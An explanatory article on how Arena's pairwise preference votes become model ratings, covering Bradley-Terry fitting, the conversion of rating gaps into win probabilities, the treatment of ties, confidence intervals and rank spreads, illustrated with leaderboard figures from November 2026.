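# What rating gaps from pairwise preference votes say about AI models' capability and safety

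## What is a preference rating, and where do the gaps come from?

A preference rating is a number that summarizes how often people choose one AI model's answers over other models' answers. The best-known ratings come from Arena, a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into leaderboards with one score per model, and a rating gap is the difference between two scores on the same leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard of 427 models with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-ranked model (Arena, 2026). How large a 7-point lead is, and what it measures, depends on how Arena converts votes into points.

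The site opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their group LMSYS. A week after the launch, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the first leaderboard covered nine models and was based on 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B on top. The project later took the name LMArena and became a company in 2025. It announced $150 million of new funding in January 2026 and shortened its name to Arena early that year. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it makes money by selling evaluations to enterprises, developers and AI labs, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers. The text board alone now has 9.2 million votes, and Arena also runs other boards. On the web-development board (WebDev), users compare working web pages. In June 2026 Arena added an agent board, and in October it added an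 "Alignment Index" of agents' unauthorized or deceptive behaviour. Both rely mainly on what happens during agents' working sessions.

### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose someone asks Arena for a polite email to a landlord. Two answers appear side by side, without the models' names. The user can ask follow-up questions, which go to the same two models, and then votes. The names appear only after the vote. The next prompt goes to a newly drawn pair of models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. A battle consists of one prompt or short conversation, two anonymous answers, and one vote.

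LMArena tells new users that instead of picking a winner, they can call the answers tied or say that neither meets their standards. Early rating code, which a user quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?*, treated those two verdicts identically, giving each model half a point. Under that rule, a tie between two excellent emails affects the ratings in the same way as a rejection of two useless ones. A rating measures how a model does against other models, so if every model improved equally, no gap would change.

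Arena counts a vote toward its ratings only if the models' names were hidden from the voter, so it excludes votes from the mode in which users choose the two models themselves. For ordinary battles, Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives each public model a roughly uniform chance of selection, with adjustments, and requires at least one public model in every battle. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename.

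Since May 2026, the text leaderboard has also included votes from a second source. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site interrupts 10% of its ordinary one-model chats and turns them into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles start mid-conversation and tend to involve longer and harder prompts, especially coding ones. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them when it computes the ratings.

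### Which votes survive

Arena discards a fair share of the votes it collects. Because some prompts recur often, it limits how many battles it keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It then removes votes from conversations in which a language model detects the user trying to make a model reveal its identity ("What is your name?"), because such votes may no longer be blind. These make up less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded voters whose choices look statistically anomalous, for instance because they seem to click without regard to the answers.

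These filters are sensible, but none of them checks whether the winning answer was correct. If the landlord email cites a tenancy law that doesn't exist and the user prefers it anyway, the vote still counts. Arena seems to recognise the issue, since its *Product Changelog* records that it added a separate ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026.

### From votes to points

Arena publishes its scores on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A 400-point gap means the higher-rated model is predicted to win a battle with odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of zero means even odds. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

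The name "Elo" causes some confusion because it also refers to a method for computing the scores, and Arena no longer uses that method. The Elo method updates ratings after every game. It calculates each side's expected score from the two current ratings, counting a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. It then subtracts the expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant, K, and adds the result to the side's rating. A larger K makes ratings respond faster to new results but also fluctuate more.

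The order of battles can affect the ratings. For example, two models both start at 1,000, with K at 32. Model A wins the first battle and rises to 1,016, while Model B drops to 984. B wins the second battle. Because B is now slightly lower-rated, its win earns a little over 17 points, compared with 16 for A's win. B finishes about 3 points ahead, even though each model has won once. If the two battles were reversed, A would finish about 3 points ahead.

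The 1952 Bradley-Terry model avoids this. It assigns each competitor one fixed strength and makes the odds of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. A computer fits the model by finding the strengths that make the full record of votes most probable. The fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter, and one win each gives a gap of exactly zero. It also uses indirect evidence, which matters a good deal with 427 models on the board. If A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, then A is rated above B even if the two have never been compared.

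Arena started with the Elo method and switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, when it had 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of that month gives the reasons. Elo ratings had swung considerably. The team first tried shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results, which steadied the ratings but made the confidence intervals (the ranges within which ratings could plausibly vary because of chance in which votes came in) too wide. The more basic problem was that Elo suits chess better than Arena. Chess players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and a federation needs a rule it can apply game by game. Arena has the full history of battles, and most models stay the same from one day to the next. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds the theoretical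 point that if a true fixed strength exists, the Bradley-Terry estimate, which uses all the votes at once, converges to it as votes accumulate, while Elo's game-by-game estimate does not.

The change hardly altered the order of the models, as LMSYS observed. It made the ratings more stable and improved their confidence intervals, but it assumed that models do not change over time. That assumption was tested immediately, when Arena separated the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which it had been pooling. The older version was rated 1201 and the newer 1152, a gap of 49 points, or seven times Carbon's lead in November 2026. LMSYS could not say whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had shifted between the two periods.

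Uneven numbers of battles are another worry. In a comparison of rating methods publicised by the University of Michigan (2025), Bradley-Terry gave accurate rankings only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and the researchers warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena's vote counts are very uneven. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to rare kinds of battle, which stops the most popular models from dominating the fit. But reweighting doesn't add votes, and Arena acknowledges that it widens the intervals.

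A public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before its score appears. If Arena gathered those votes before the model's release, it marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena lists each score with its confidence interval and a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. The default text score includes style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena's open-source package, *Arena-Rank*, computes the published ratings, and anyone can run it on the portion of the votes that Arena releases.

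### Who quotes the gaps

Arena does so itself, as the "7 points above rank 2" line shows, and so does the technology press. In mid-November 2026 the Chinese news site IT之家 (IT Home) ran a headline about Gemini 4 Carbon's strong debut at the top of the board. The article then explained that the model's 4-point lead was within the margin of error and that the top two models should count as tied. Investors sometimes get the ranking without any scores. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), part of the bank's weekly note, lists the models in order from 1 to 40. The research group Epoch AI includes Arena scores among its benchmarks, next to tests with right and wrong answers.

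AI labs have the most at stake, and the effort they put into Arena suggests that customers consider its ratings. Labs use Arena to test unreleased models, often several variants of the same one, and receive the results privately. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests in the first two years. Some labs also tune models to rank higher on the leaderboard. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Arena, and Arena said publicly that Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

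### One week in November 2026

The figures below come from the 16 to 22 November issue of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's boards. Arena's own text page for 22 November lists scores for these five text models that are within a point of the report's.

| Board | Model (reasoning setting) | Score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 | ±10 | 4,262 |
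| Text | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 | ±5 | 27,193 |
| Text | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 | ±6 | 16,158 |
| Text | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 | ±9 | 5,216 |
| Text | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 | ±3 | 84,188 |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | 1824 | ±16 | 2,042 |
| Web development | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1769 | ±15 | 2,093 |
| Web development | GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1766 | ±15 | 1,913 |

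Gemini is Google's family of models, Muse is Meta's, Claude is Anthropic's and GPT is OpenAI's. The words in brackets describe how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and they differ from row to row. Claude Fable 5.2 appears at one setting on the text board and at another on the web-development board. The setting alone can change a model's score. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 twice on the text board, at 1,503 with the "High" setting and at 1,496 with no setting given. That 7-point gap is as large as the one between first and second place. The models also differ in cost, with the median text task costing $0.05 on Carbon and $0.24 on Fable 5.2.

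Scores from different boards can't be compared directly, because each board has its own votes and its own fit. Fable 5.2's 1824 for web development doesn't mean it is 300 points better at websites than at conversation. The web-development scores have also changed quickly. On 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at the top with 1654, which is 170 points below the November leader. Some of Arena's newer numbers look like preference ratings but aren't. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 "107 points above rank 2", but that index is based on signals from about a million agent sessions, such as task completion and how reliably the agent uses the command line, so those 107 points aren't comparable to Carbon's 7.

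Readers can fairly compare which of the two models leads on each board, and the leader changes between text and web development. Carbon is 24 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on text but 55 points behind on web development. Someone choosing between them will want to know whether the model with the higher rating is more capable, and whether it is safer.

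## What win probability does a gap stand for?

On the text board, Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 means that Carbon should win about 53 of every 100 battles between them, leaving ties aside for the moment. Fable 5.2's 55-point lead on web development is worth about 58 in 100. One formula gives both figures. If d is the rating gap, the higher-rated model wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

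The formula is the Bradley-Terry model rewritten in rating points. In that model, each competitor has a positive strength, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). An AI model with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Its odds of winning are the ratio of the strengths, 3 to 1.

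The Elo scale turns that ratio into a difference. A model's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. Subtracting one rating from another cancels the constant, so the gap d is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Odds of 3 to 1 give a gap of about 191 points. A gap of d corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400), and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the win probability P.

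| Gap in points | Odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

When two models' ratings are close, each point of rating gap adds about 0.14 percentage points to the higher-rated model's win probability. Carbon's 7-point lead over second-placed Argon corresponds to a win probability of 51.0%, or 510 wins in a thousand battles. This approximation works well for gaps up to about 100 points. Beyond that, each extra point adds less. The first 200 points add 26 percentage points to the win probability, and the next 200 add 15.

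Rating gaps can be added together, unlike win probabilities. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time. Real votes do not always follow this rule, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that it fails systematically for closely related models. On the default text board, which applies style control, the probability refers to answers of equal length and formatting.

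### Why "1.6% ahead" is an empty statement

A lead expressed as a percentage of a score isn't meaningful, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Carbon's 24-point lead is 1.6% of Fable 5.2's 1,503 points. The same lead would be 4.8% if Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every score, and 0.2% if it added 10,000. Carbon's win probability would be 53.4% in all three cases.

The votes don't determine where the scale's zero is, so whoever fits the model has to choose it, for instance by fixing one competitor's score or by making all the scores average zero. Arena has described multiplying the fitted strengths by 400 and adding 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation". Ratios of scores are therefore meaningless, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as a day at 10°C, and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. Each board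 also has its own zero, which is one more reason not to compare scores across boards.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has nonetheless reported Arena gaps as percentages in two successive editions of its widely quoted annual survey. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the difference between the first and tenth models fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year, and the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.26% to 1.70%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) continues the practice, although it usually prints the points as well. That makes it possible to work out what its percentages stand for:

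| Comparison in the 2026 edition | Gap in points | Stanford's percentage | Win probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed vs best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73.1% |
| The same, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| The same, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57.0% |
| Best US vs best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |

(An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.)

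The percentages have no fixed definition. The 2026 edition gives the 49-point gap as 3.3% in its chapter highlights, which is the gap divided by the leader's 1,503 points, and as 3.4% in the main text, which is the gap divided by the follower's 1,454. Top scores have also risen since 2023, so a gap that stayed the same in points would look smaller every year as a percentage.

Stanford's broader conclusion, that the leading models moved closer together between 2023 and 2026, holds in points as well as in percentages. But the percentages distort the size of the remaining differences, and journalists have reported them as measures of performance. Scientific American reported that the top model had "scored about 12% higher" than the tenth in early 2024. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", and compared this with gaps of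 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on benchmarks in 2023. Those benchmarks count correct answers, so their scores have a real zero. The rating scale behind the 2.7% has no real zero, so that figure can't be part of the same trend as the benchmark gaps.

### What a tie does to the percentage

So far this section has treated every battle as a win or a loss, but voters also declare many ties. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that unrelated models tied in 35% of their battles, while versions of the same model tied in 44%.

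The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so LMSYS counted each tie as half a win. This makes P an expected score, equal to the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie. A 100-point gap still gives 64%, but the higher-rated model may win far fewer than 64% of its battles with the lower-rated one.

A 100-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, with each tie counted as half a win. If 30% of the battles between two models end in ties, those ties contribute 15 percentage points, so the higher-rated model must win 49% of the battles and lose 21%. It therefore wins less than half of all battles, but 70% of those in which the voter picks a side. At the extreme, 28% wins, 72% ties and no losses would also produce a 100-point gap.

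Not all studies of such votes follow the half-win rule. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyzes Arena data, keeps the rule for ordinary ties but discards votes that both answers were bad. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which covers the French government's comparison site Compar:IA, drops ties entirely. The choice of rule can change the gap substantially. In the example above, the half-win rule turns 49% wins and 21% losses into a 100-point gap. Without the ties, the same votes split 70% to 30%, which is a 147-point gap. Both gaps are correct, but the
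 second describes only decisive battles, while the first covers them all. A reader comparing gaps from two studies needs to know which rule each used.

### Models with a third outcome

Statisticians have had better ways to handle ties since the 1960s. Two of these methods add a number, ν, to the Bradley-Terry model to control how common ties are. Below, a and b are the strengths of the two competitors.

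In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge can't tell two competitors apart when the difference between them falls below a threshold. The first competitor wins with probability a/(a + νb), the second wins with probability b/(νa + b), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson's 1970 model gives a win by the first competitor the weight a, a win by the second the weight b, and a tie the weight ν√(ab). Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The odds of a win against a loss are still a to b, so a 100-point gap means that the stronger competitor wins 64% of the battles that don't end in a tie, not that its expected score is 64%.

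The two formulas give fairly similar forecasts. If equally strong AI models tie in 30% of battles, then at a gap of 100 points Rao and Kupper's formula predicts 49% wins, 28% ties and 23% losses for the higher-rated model. Davidson's predicts about 45%, 29% and 26%. In both, ties become rarer as the gap grows.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested these models on 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 models. About 20% of the comparisons were ties, well below the share that Bakshi and colleagues found, possibly because the two teams treated "both are bad" votes differently. The classical models fitted the wins acceptably, but their tie predictions were off by more than 10%. A single ν implies that all equally matched pairs tie equally often, but in Arena some of these pairs tie more often than others.

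Ameli and colleagues built each pair's tie parameter from contributions by its two models, because the data contained 3,455 pairs and many separate parameters would have been based on few votes. Using more factors per model allowed a richer description of its tie behaviour. With 20 factors per model, the typical error in a pair's predicted number of ties fell from about 104 to 17 under Rao and Kupper's formula. That is a sixfold improvement on this measure, although the team claims two orders of magnitude in their introduction.

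Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers fitted the models to 90% of the votes and predicted the remaining 10%. The error on those predictions was 67 with the original single parameter, 32 with ten factors and 66 with twenty. Ten factors seem to be a real improvement, but twenty seem to be too many, because the twenty-factor model partly fitted noise in its training data.

The framework also adds covariance, which allows the random variation in two models' performance to be related. If two models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, the difference between them varies less, so a given gap in average strength should produce more one-sided results. The formula divides the gap by a measure of how much that pair's difference varies. The same gap can then correspond to different win probabilities for different pairs, and the table near the start of this section would need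 a separate version for each pair.

These choices don't change the leaderboard's order much. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 configurations of the statistical models and found them highly correlated, with the top places especially stable. Covariance affected the order more than the handling of ties did. How ties are handled therefore mostly doesn't matter for knowing which model ranks higher, but it does matter for converting a gap into a win probability.

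### Do ties mean that two models are equally good?

The half-win rule and the two classical models all assume that a tie is evidence of similar strength. Under the half-win rule, a tie between a strong model and a weak one pulls their ratings together. This makes sense in chess, where a weak player has to play well to draw with a champion. It makes less sense for chatbots, because a strong one and a weak one can tie simply by both answering an easy question correctly, such as what the capital of France is.

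Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested the assumption on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search-assisted models and 30,000 between models that can read images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the battles were ties. The researchers used four rating systems: Elo; a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every battle; Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is; and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed to match players on Xbox Live.

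For each system, the team went through the battles in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie when the two models' chances were close enough, and a win or a loss otherwise. Then they repeated the process without updating the ratings after ties. They still predicted the ties, so if ties carried useful information about strength, the predictions should have become worse.

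Leaving ties out of the rating updates made predictions slightly more accurate. Averaged over the three datasets, the relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Accuracy was low to begin with. On the search battles, for example, Bradley-Terry went from 46.3% correct to 47.3%. Skipping an equal number of battles at random hardly changed accuracy, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer votes. Leaving ties out also improved the trade-off between predicting ties and predicting wins at every setting the researchers tried.

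To find out what ties reflect, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Most other grades made no clear difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties. The gap between the two models' ratings barely mattered. Ties were less common only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

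The evidence is limited because a language model, rather than a person, graded the prompts, and the accuracy gains are small. Arena also fits all its votes at once, so a result about battle-by-battle updating may not fully apply to its published scores. Still, the finding about closeness uses all 106,000 text battles and doesn't depend on the grades, and it fits poorly with any model in which ties come mainly from equal strength. Bakshi and colleagues offer some independent support, having found that pairs of models with more similar wording tie more often, and that related models mostly tie more than unrelated ones even when their scores are equally close.

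If easy prompts produce ties however strong the models are, they also shrink rating gaps. Two models that split their decisive battles 70 to 30 would be 147 points apart with no ties, 100 points apart with 30% ties, and 70 points apart with 50% ties. A site could therefore halve their gap by attracting more people with simple questions.

### How much better was the winning answer?

Even when a vote isn't a tie, it records only which response the voter preferred, not why or by how much. One person finds two landlord emails almost identical and picks the one with the friendlier sign-off. Another notices that one email cites a law that doesn't exist and picks the other. Both votes have the same effect on the ratings.

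Some evaluations do record the margin. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model compares two sets of hypotheses and chooses among five verdicts. A set judged "significantly better" scores 1 point, one judged "better" scores 0.75, and a tie scores 0.5, with correspondingly lower scores for the loser. Averaging these scores loses some of the information about margins, because a model that is always slightly better averages 0.75, the same as one that is significantly better half the time and ties the rest.

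Arena's voters can't indicate how much better one answer is than the other. If a model's answers are always slightly clearer and nine in ten voters notice, it will lead by about 380 points. A model that gives far better answers to half the prompts and slightly worse answers to the other half may have no lead.

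## When is a gap larger than the noise?

Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon predicts 510 wins in every thousand battles. A fair coin tossed a thousand times lands heads 510 times or more in about 27% of attempts, so luck alone could easily produce such a lead. Whether a gap amounts to more than luck depends mainly on how many votes lie behind each of the two ratings. (Votes can also be biased, but collecting more of them doesn't fix that.)

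### How wide should an interval be?

A model wins half its battles on average against opponents exactly as strong as itself, if there are no ties. Over n battles, the share it wins varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 battles.

Near even odds, one percentage point of win probability is worth about 7 rating points. More exactly, the conversion factor is 4 × (400/ln 10), or 695 points per unit of probability. Multiplying it by 1/(2√n) gives a standard error of about 347/√n points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so its half-width is

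1.96 × (400/ln 10) × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n points

Halving the interval's width therefore takes four times as many votes. A model that has just reached Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes has an interval of about ±22 points. That 44-point range is wider than the 26-point gap between first and tenth place on the text board.

The formula matches Arena's published figures fairly well. The votes and published intervals below come from IT之家's report for 16 to 22 November.

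| Board | Model | Votes | 681/√n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,262 | 10.4 | ±10 |
| Text | Gemini 4 Argon | 27,193 | 4.1 | ±5 |
| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64,074 | 2.7 | ±4 |
| Text | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,188 | 2.3 | ±3 |
| Web development | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,913 | 15.6 | ±15 |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,042 | 15.1 | ±16 |
| Web development | Qwen 3.8 (0902) | 25,449 | 4.3 | ±6 |

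For models with a few thousand votes, the two columns agree to within a point. For models with tens of thousands, the published intervals are usually a point or so wider. Part of the reason is that the formula assumes opponents of equal strength, which are the most informative. A win over a much weaker model is expected, so it provides little evidence of the winner's strength. If all the opponents were 200 points weaker, the interval would be 17% wider, and at 400 points it would be 74% wider. The opponents' ratings are also estimates, although their errors partly cancel when a model has met dozens of them. The rest of the difference comes from how Arena calculates its intervals.

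### How Arena calculates its intervals

Until July 2025, Arena calculated the interval around each AI model's score with the bootstrap, a method that imitates collecting the votes again. From a record of, say, a million votes, a computer draws a million at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some votes appear several times in the new record and others not at all. The computer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the new record to get a score for every AI model, then repeats the process many times. The spread of an AI model's scores across the repetitions gives its interval.

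The bootstrap is sound but slow, because every repetition needs a new fit. According to Arena's changelog, the site replaced it in July 2025 with a formula that needs only one fit, after checking that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. LMSYS had already recommended a formula of this kind in 2024. When it replayed 213,576 votes, the formula's intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap's in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones. On simulated votes, where the true strengths were known, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time, regardless of the number of models.

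In the formula, H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as a rating moves away from its best value, and G measures how far the actual results scatter around the predicted ones. For a single model, the variance of the rating is G/H². (With many models, H and G become matrices, and statisticians call this a "sandwich" estimate because G sits between two inverted copies of H.) After n even battles without ties, H and G both equal n/4, so the variance is 4/n, which gives the 681/√n above when converted to rating points.

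Ties between equally strong models narrow the interval, because a tie scores exactly the expected one half and adds nothing to the scatter. If 30% of battles are ties, G falls by 30% and the interval narrows by 16%. Carbon's calculated half-width would then drop from 10.4 to 8.7 points, so the close match between 10.4 and the published ±10 may be partly a coincidence.

Counting ties as half-wins narrows the interval, but it shrinks the gap between two models by more, so they are no easier to tell apart. How easily they can be told apart depends on the number of decisive votes, so 10,000 battles with 30% ties separate two models about as well as 7,000 battles with no ties. The votes from interrupted one-model chats are all decisive, because Arena discards such a battle if the user skips the vote.

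Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models meets, which widens the intervals. Suppose a model has 1,000 battles against one opponent and 10 against another. For the two opponents to count equally, each of the 10 rare battles must weigh as much as 100 of the common ones, so the result depends heavily on how those 10 happened to go. In this extreme case, the 1,010 votes are only about as precise as 40 evenly spread ones.

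The effect is much milder on the real board, but it may explain why the simple formula underestimates the margin of error for older models, which have met many opponents, some of them rarely. Claude Opus 4.7 has 64,074 votes and a published margin of ±4, which the formula would give for only about 29,000 votes.

### Testing the gap between two models

Each model's interval describes the uncertainty of one score, but the uncertainty of a gap comes from both scores. It is smaller than the sum of the two half-widths because large errors in both scores seldom push the gap in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so half-widths a and b combine to √(a² + b²). A gap larger than this is statistically significant at the 95% level, or "decided" for short.

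The errors in two models' ratings aren't quite independent, because one fit produces both ratings. This hardly matters with dozens of opponents on the board. Anyone with the votes can avoid assuming independence by using Arena's ranking code, which can calculate how the errors of each pair of ratings are related.

For Carbon and Argon, the half-widths of 10 and 5 combine to 11. The gap is therefore 7 ± 11 points, from Argon leading by 4 to Carbon leading by 18, so either model could be ahead. The gap was 4 points a week earlier and still 7 a week later. It grew from 4 to 7 without any new votes for Carbon, whose count fell slightly from 4,273 to 4,262. Over the same week, Argon gained more than 6,000 votes and its rating fell by 2 points.

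Carbon leads Meta's Muse Wonder by 16 ± 12 points, a gap larger than the margin of error. The same is true of its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on text (24 ± 13 points) and its deficit to that model on web development (55 ± 22 points).

The calculation is quick and can prevent mistakes. In mid-November, IT之家 described Fable 5.2's 23-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the web-development board as a clear advantage. The half-widths were 21 and 12, so the lead was 23 ± 24, slightly too small to rule out a tie. A week later, after Fable 5.2's votes had risen from 1,215 to 2,042, the lead was 5 points.

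### Overlapping intervals and the rank spread

Many readers use a simpler test and treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. Arena does something similar when it calculates the two ends of a rank spread:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

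Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a stricter standard for declaring a winner than the direct test. If each rating has a margin of ±a, the two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 2a, while the direct test needs 1.41a. The overlap rule is like testing at the 99.4% level instead of 95%, and a given gap needs about twice as many votes to pass it.

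Carbon and Muse Wonder count as tied when their intervals are compared, although the direct test puts Carbon ahead. Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537 and Muse Wonder's from 1,505 to 1,517, so in rounded figures they touch at a single point. Because no model's lower limit is above 1,517, Muse Wonder's best possible rank is first.

Rank spreads can overlap even when the intervals don't. Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place on the text board, has an interval from 1,500 to 1,512, which lies entirely below Carbon's. Only Carbon and Argon have lower limits above 1,512, so Opus 5.5 could be third. Carbon could also be third, because Argon and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have upper limits above Carbon's lower limit of 1,517. Arena's definition therefore counts the two models as tied, even though the gap between them is 21 ± 12 points. But Carbon can be third only if both Argon and Neon are above it,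 and Opus 5.5 can be third only if Neon is below it. Opus 5.5 is below Carbon in every set of scores within the published intervals.

The rank spread is still a reasonable estimate of where a model might stand on the whole leaderboard, but it is a poor test of whether one particular model beats another.

### How many votes does a small gap need?

If two models have n votes each, the half-width of the interval around their gap is 681 × √2/√n, or about 963/√n. For the half-width to equal the gap, each model needs about (963/gap)² votes. With that many votes, a real gap of that size has only an even chance of passing the test, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80% chance takes about twice as many votes.

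| True gap | Expected score | Votes per model, 50% chance | Votes per model, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 37,100 | 75,800 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,300 | 18,900 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,300 | 4,700 |

These figures assume even battles, no ties and no reweighting. Most new models can collect enough votes within weeks to detect a 20-point gap, but of the top ten models on the November text board, only Claude Opus 4.6 had enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. If the gap between Carbon and Argon stayed at 7 points and Argon's interval didn't change, Carbon would need roughly 15,000 to 19,000 votes, around four times as many as it has, to show that the gap is larger than the noise.

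Choosing which models to compare, instead of pairing them at random, saved few votes in estimating ratings when LMSYS tested it. The rule tested favours the pairs of models whose results are still most uncertain. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate every pair's win rate to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings (17,200 votes against 16,400).

### What changes with dozens of models?

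Under the 95% standard, two equally good models will appear to differ one time in twenty. That is tolerable for a single comparison, but 45 models form 990 pairs. If all 45 models were equally good, about 50 of those pairs would still appear to differ.

The risk of mistaking chance for a real difference is greatest when a reader picks out the largest gaps. If ten equally good models have 10,000 votes each, chance alone will put the highest and lowest scores about 11 points apart on average. The direct test treats any gap above 9.6 points as decided, so comparing the first model with the tenth will show a "decided" difference more often than not. Comparing neighbours on the list is safer, because sorting puts similar scores next to each other. Still, a board of 427 models has 426 neighbouring pairs, and a few of those gaps may look decided by chance. In the November top ten, none of the nine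 neighbouring gaps is large enough to count as decided.

The problem is harder to avoid with ranks, because a model's rank depends on every other model's score. Fang and colleagues describe inferring ranks as more challenging than inferring individual strengths. In 2024, LMSYS acknowledged that a ranking strictly requires intervals wide enough to contain all the true scores at once. It found these wider intervals overly cautious, so it published them alongside the ordinary ones. A less drastic 2023 procedure by Gao and colleagues, summarized in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), counts the rivals clearly above and below a model, much as Arena does, but gives the rivals slightly wider intervals.

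*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applies Holm's method, a correction for multiple comparisons, to a public set of about 140,000 Arena battles, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each. The method sorts a model's comparisons from most to least convincing and sets the highest threshold for the first. With 44 rivals, the most convincing difference must exceed about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. The threshold then drops a little with each comparison that passes, and the method stops at the first failure.

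The corrected rank intervals were identical to Arena-style rank spreads for 23 of the 45 models. Nearly all the other intervals were wider, but neither end moved by more than three places. Under both methods, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, and the next model, OpenAI's o3, could rank anywhere from second to seventh.

The close agreement is partly luck. Arena's rule doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, but it is stricter than necessary for each one, and these two faults roughly cancel out. This is a reason to use the rank spread when scanning a whole leaderboard and the direct test for a pair chosen before looking at the scores. Even the corrected intervals are guaranteed only for each model separately, not for whichever model ranks first.

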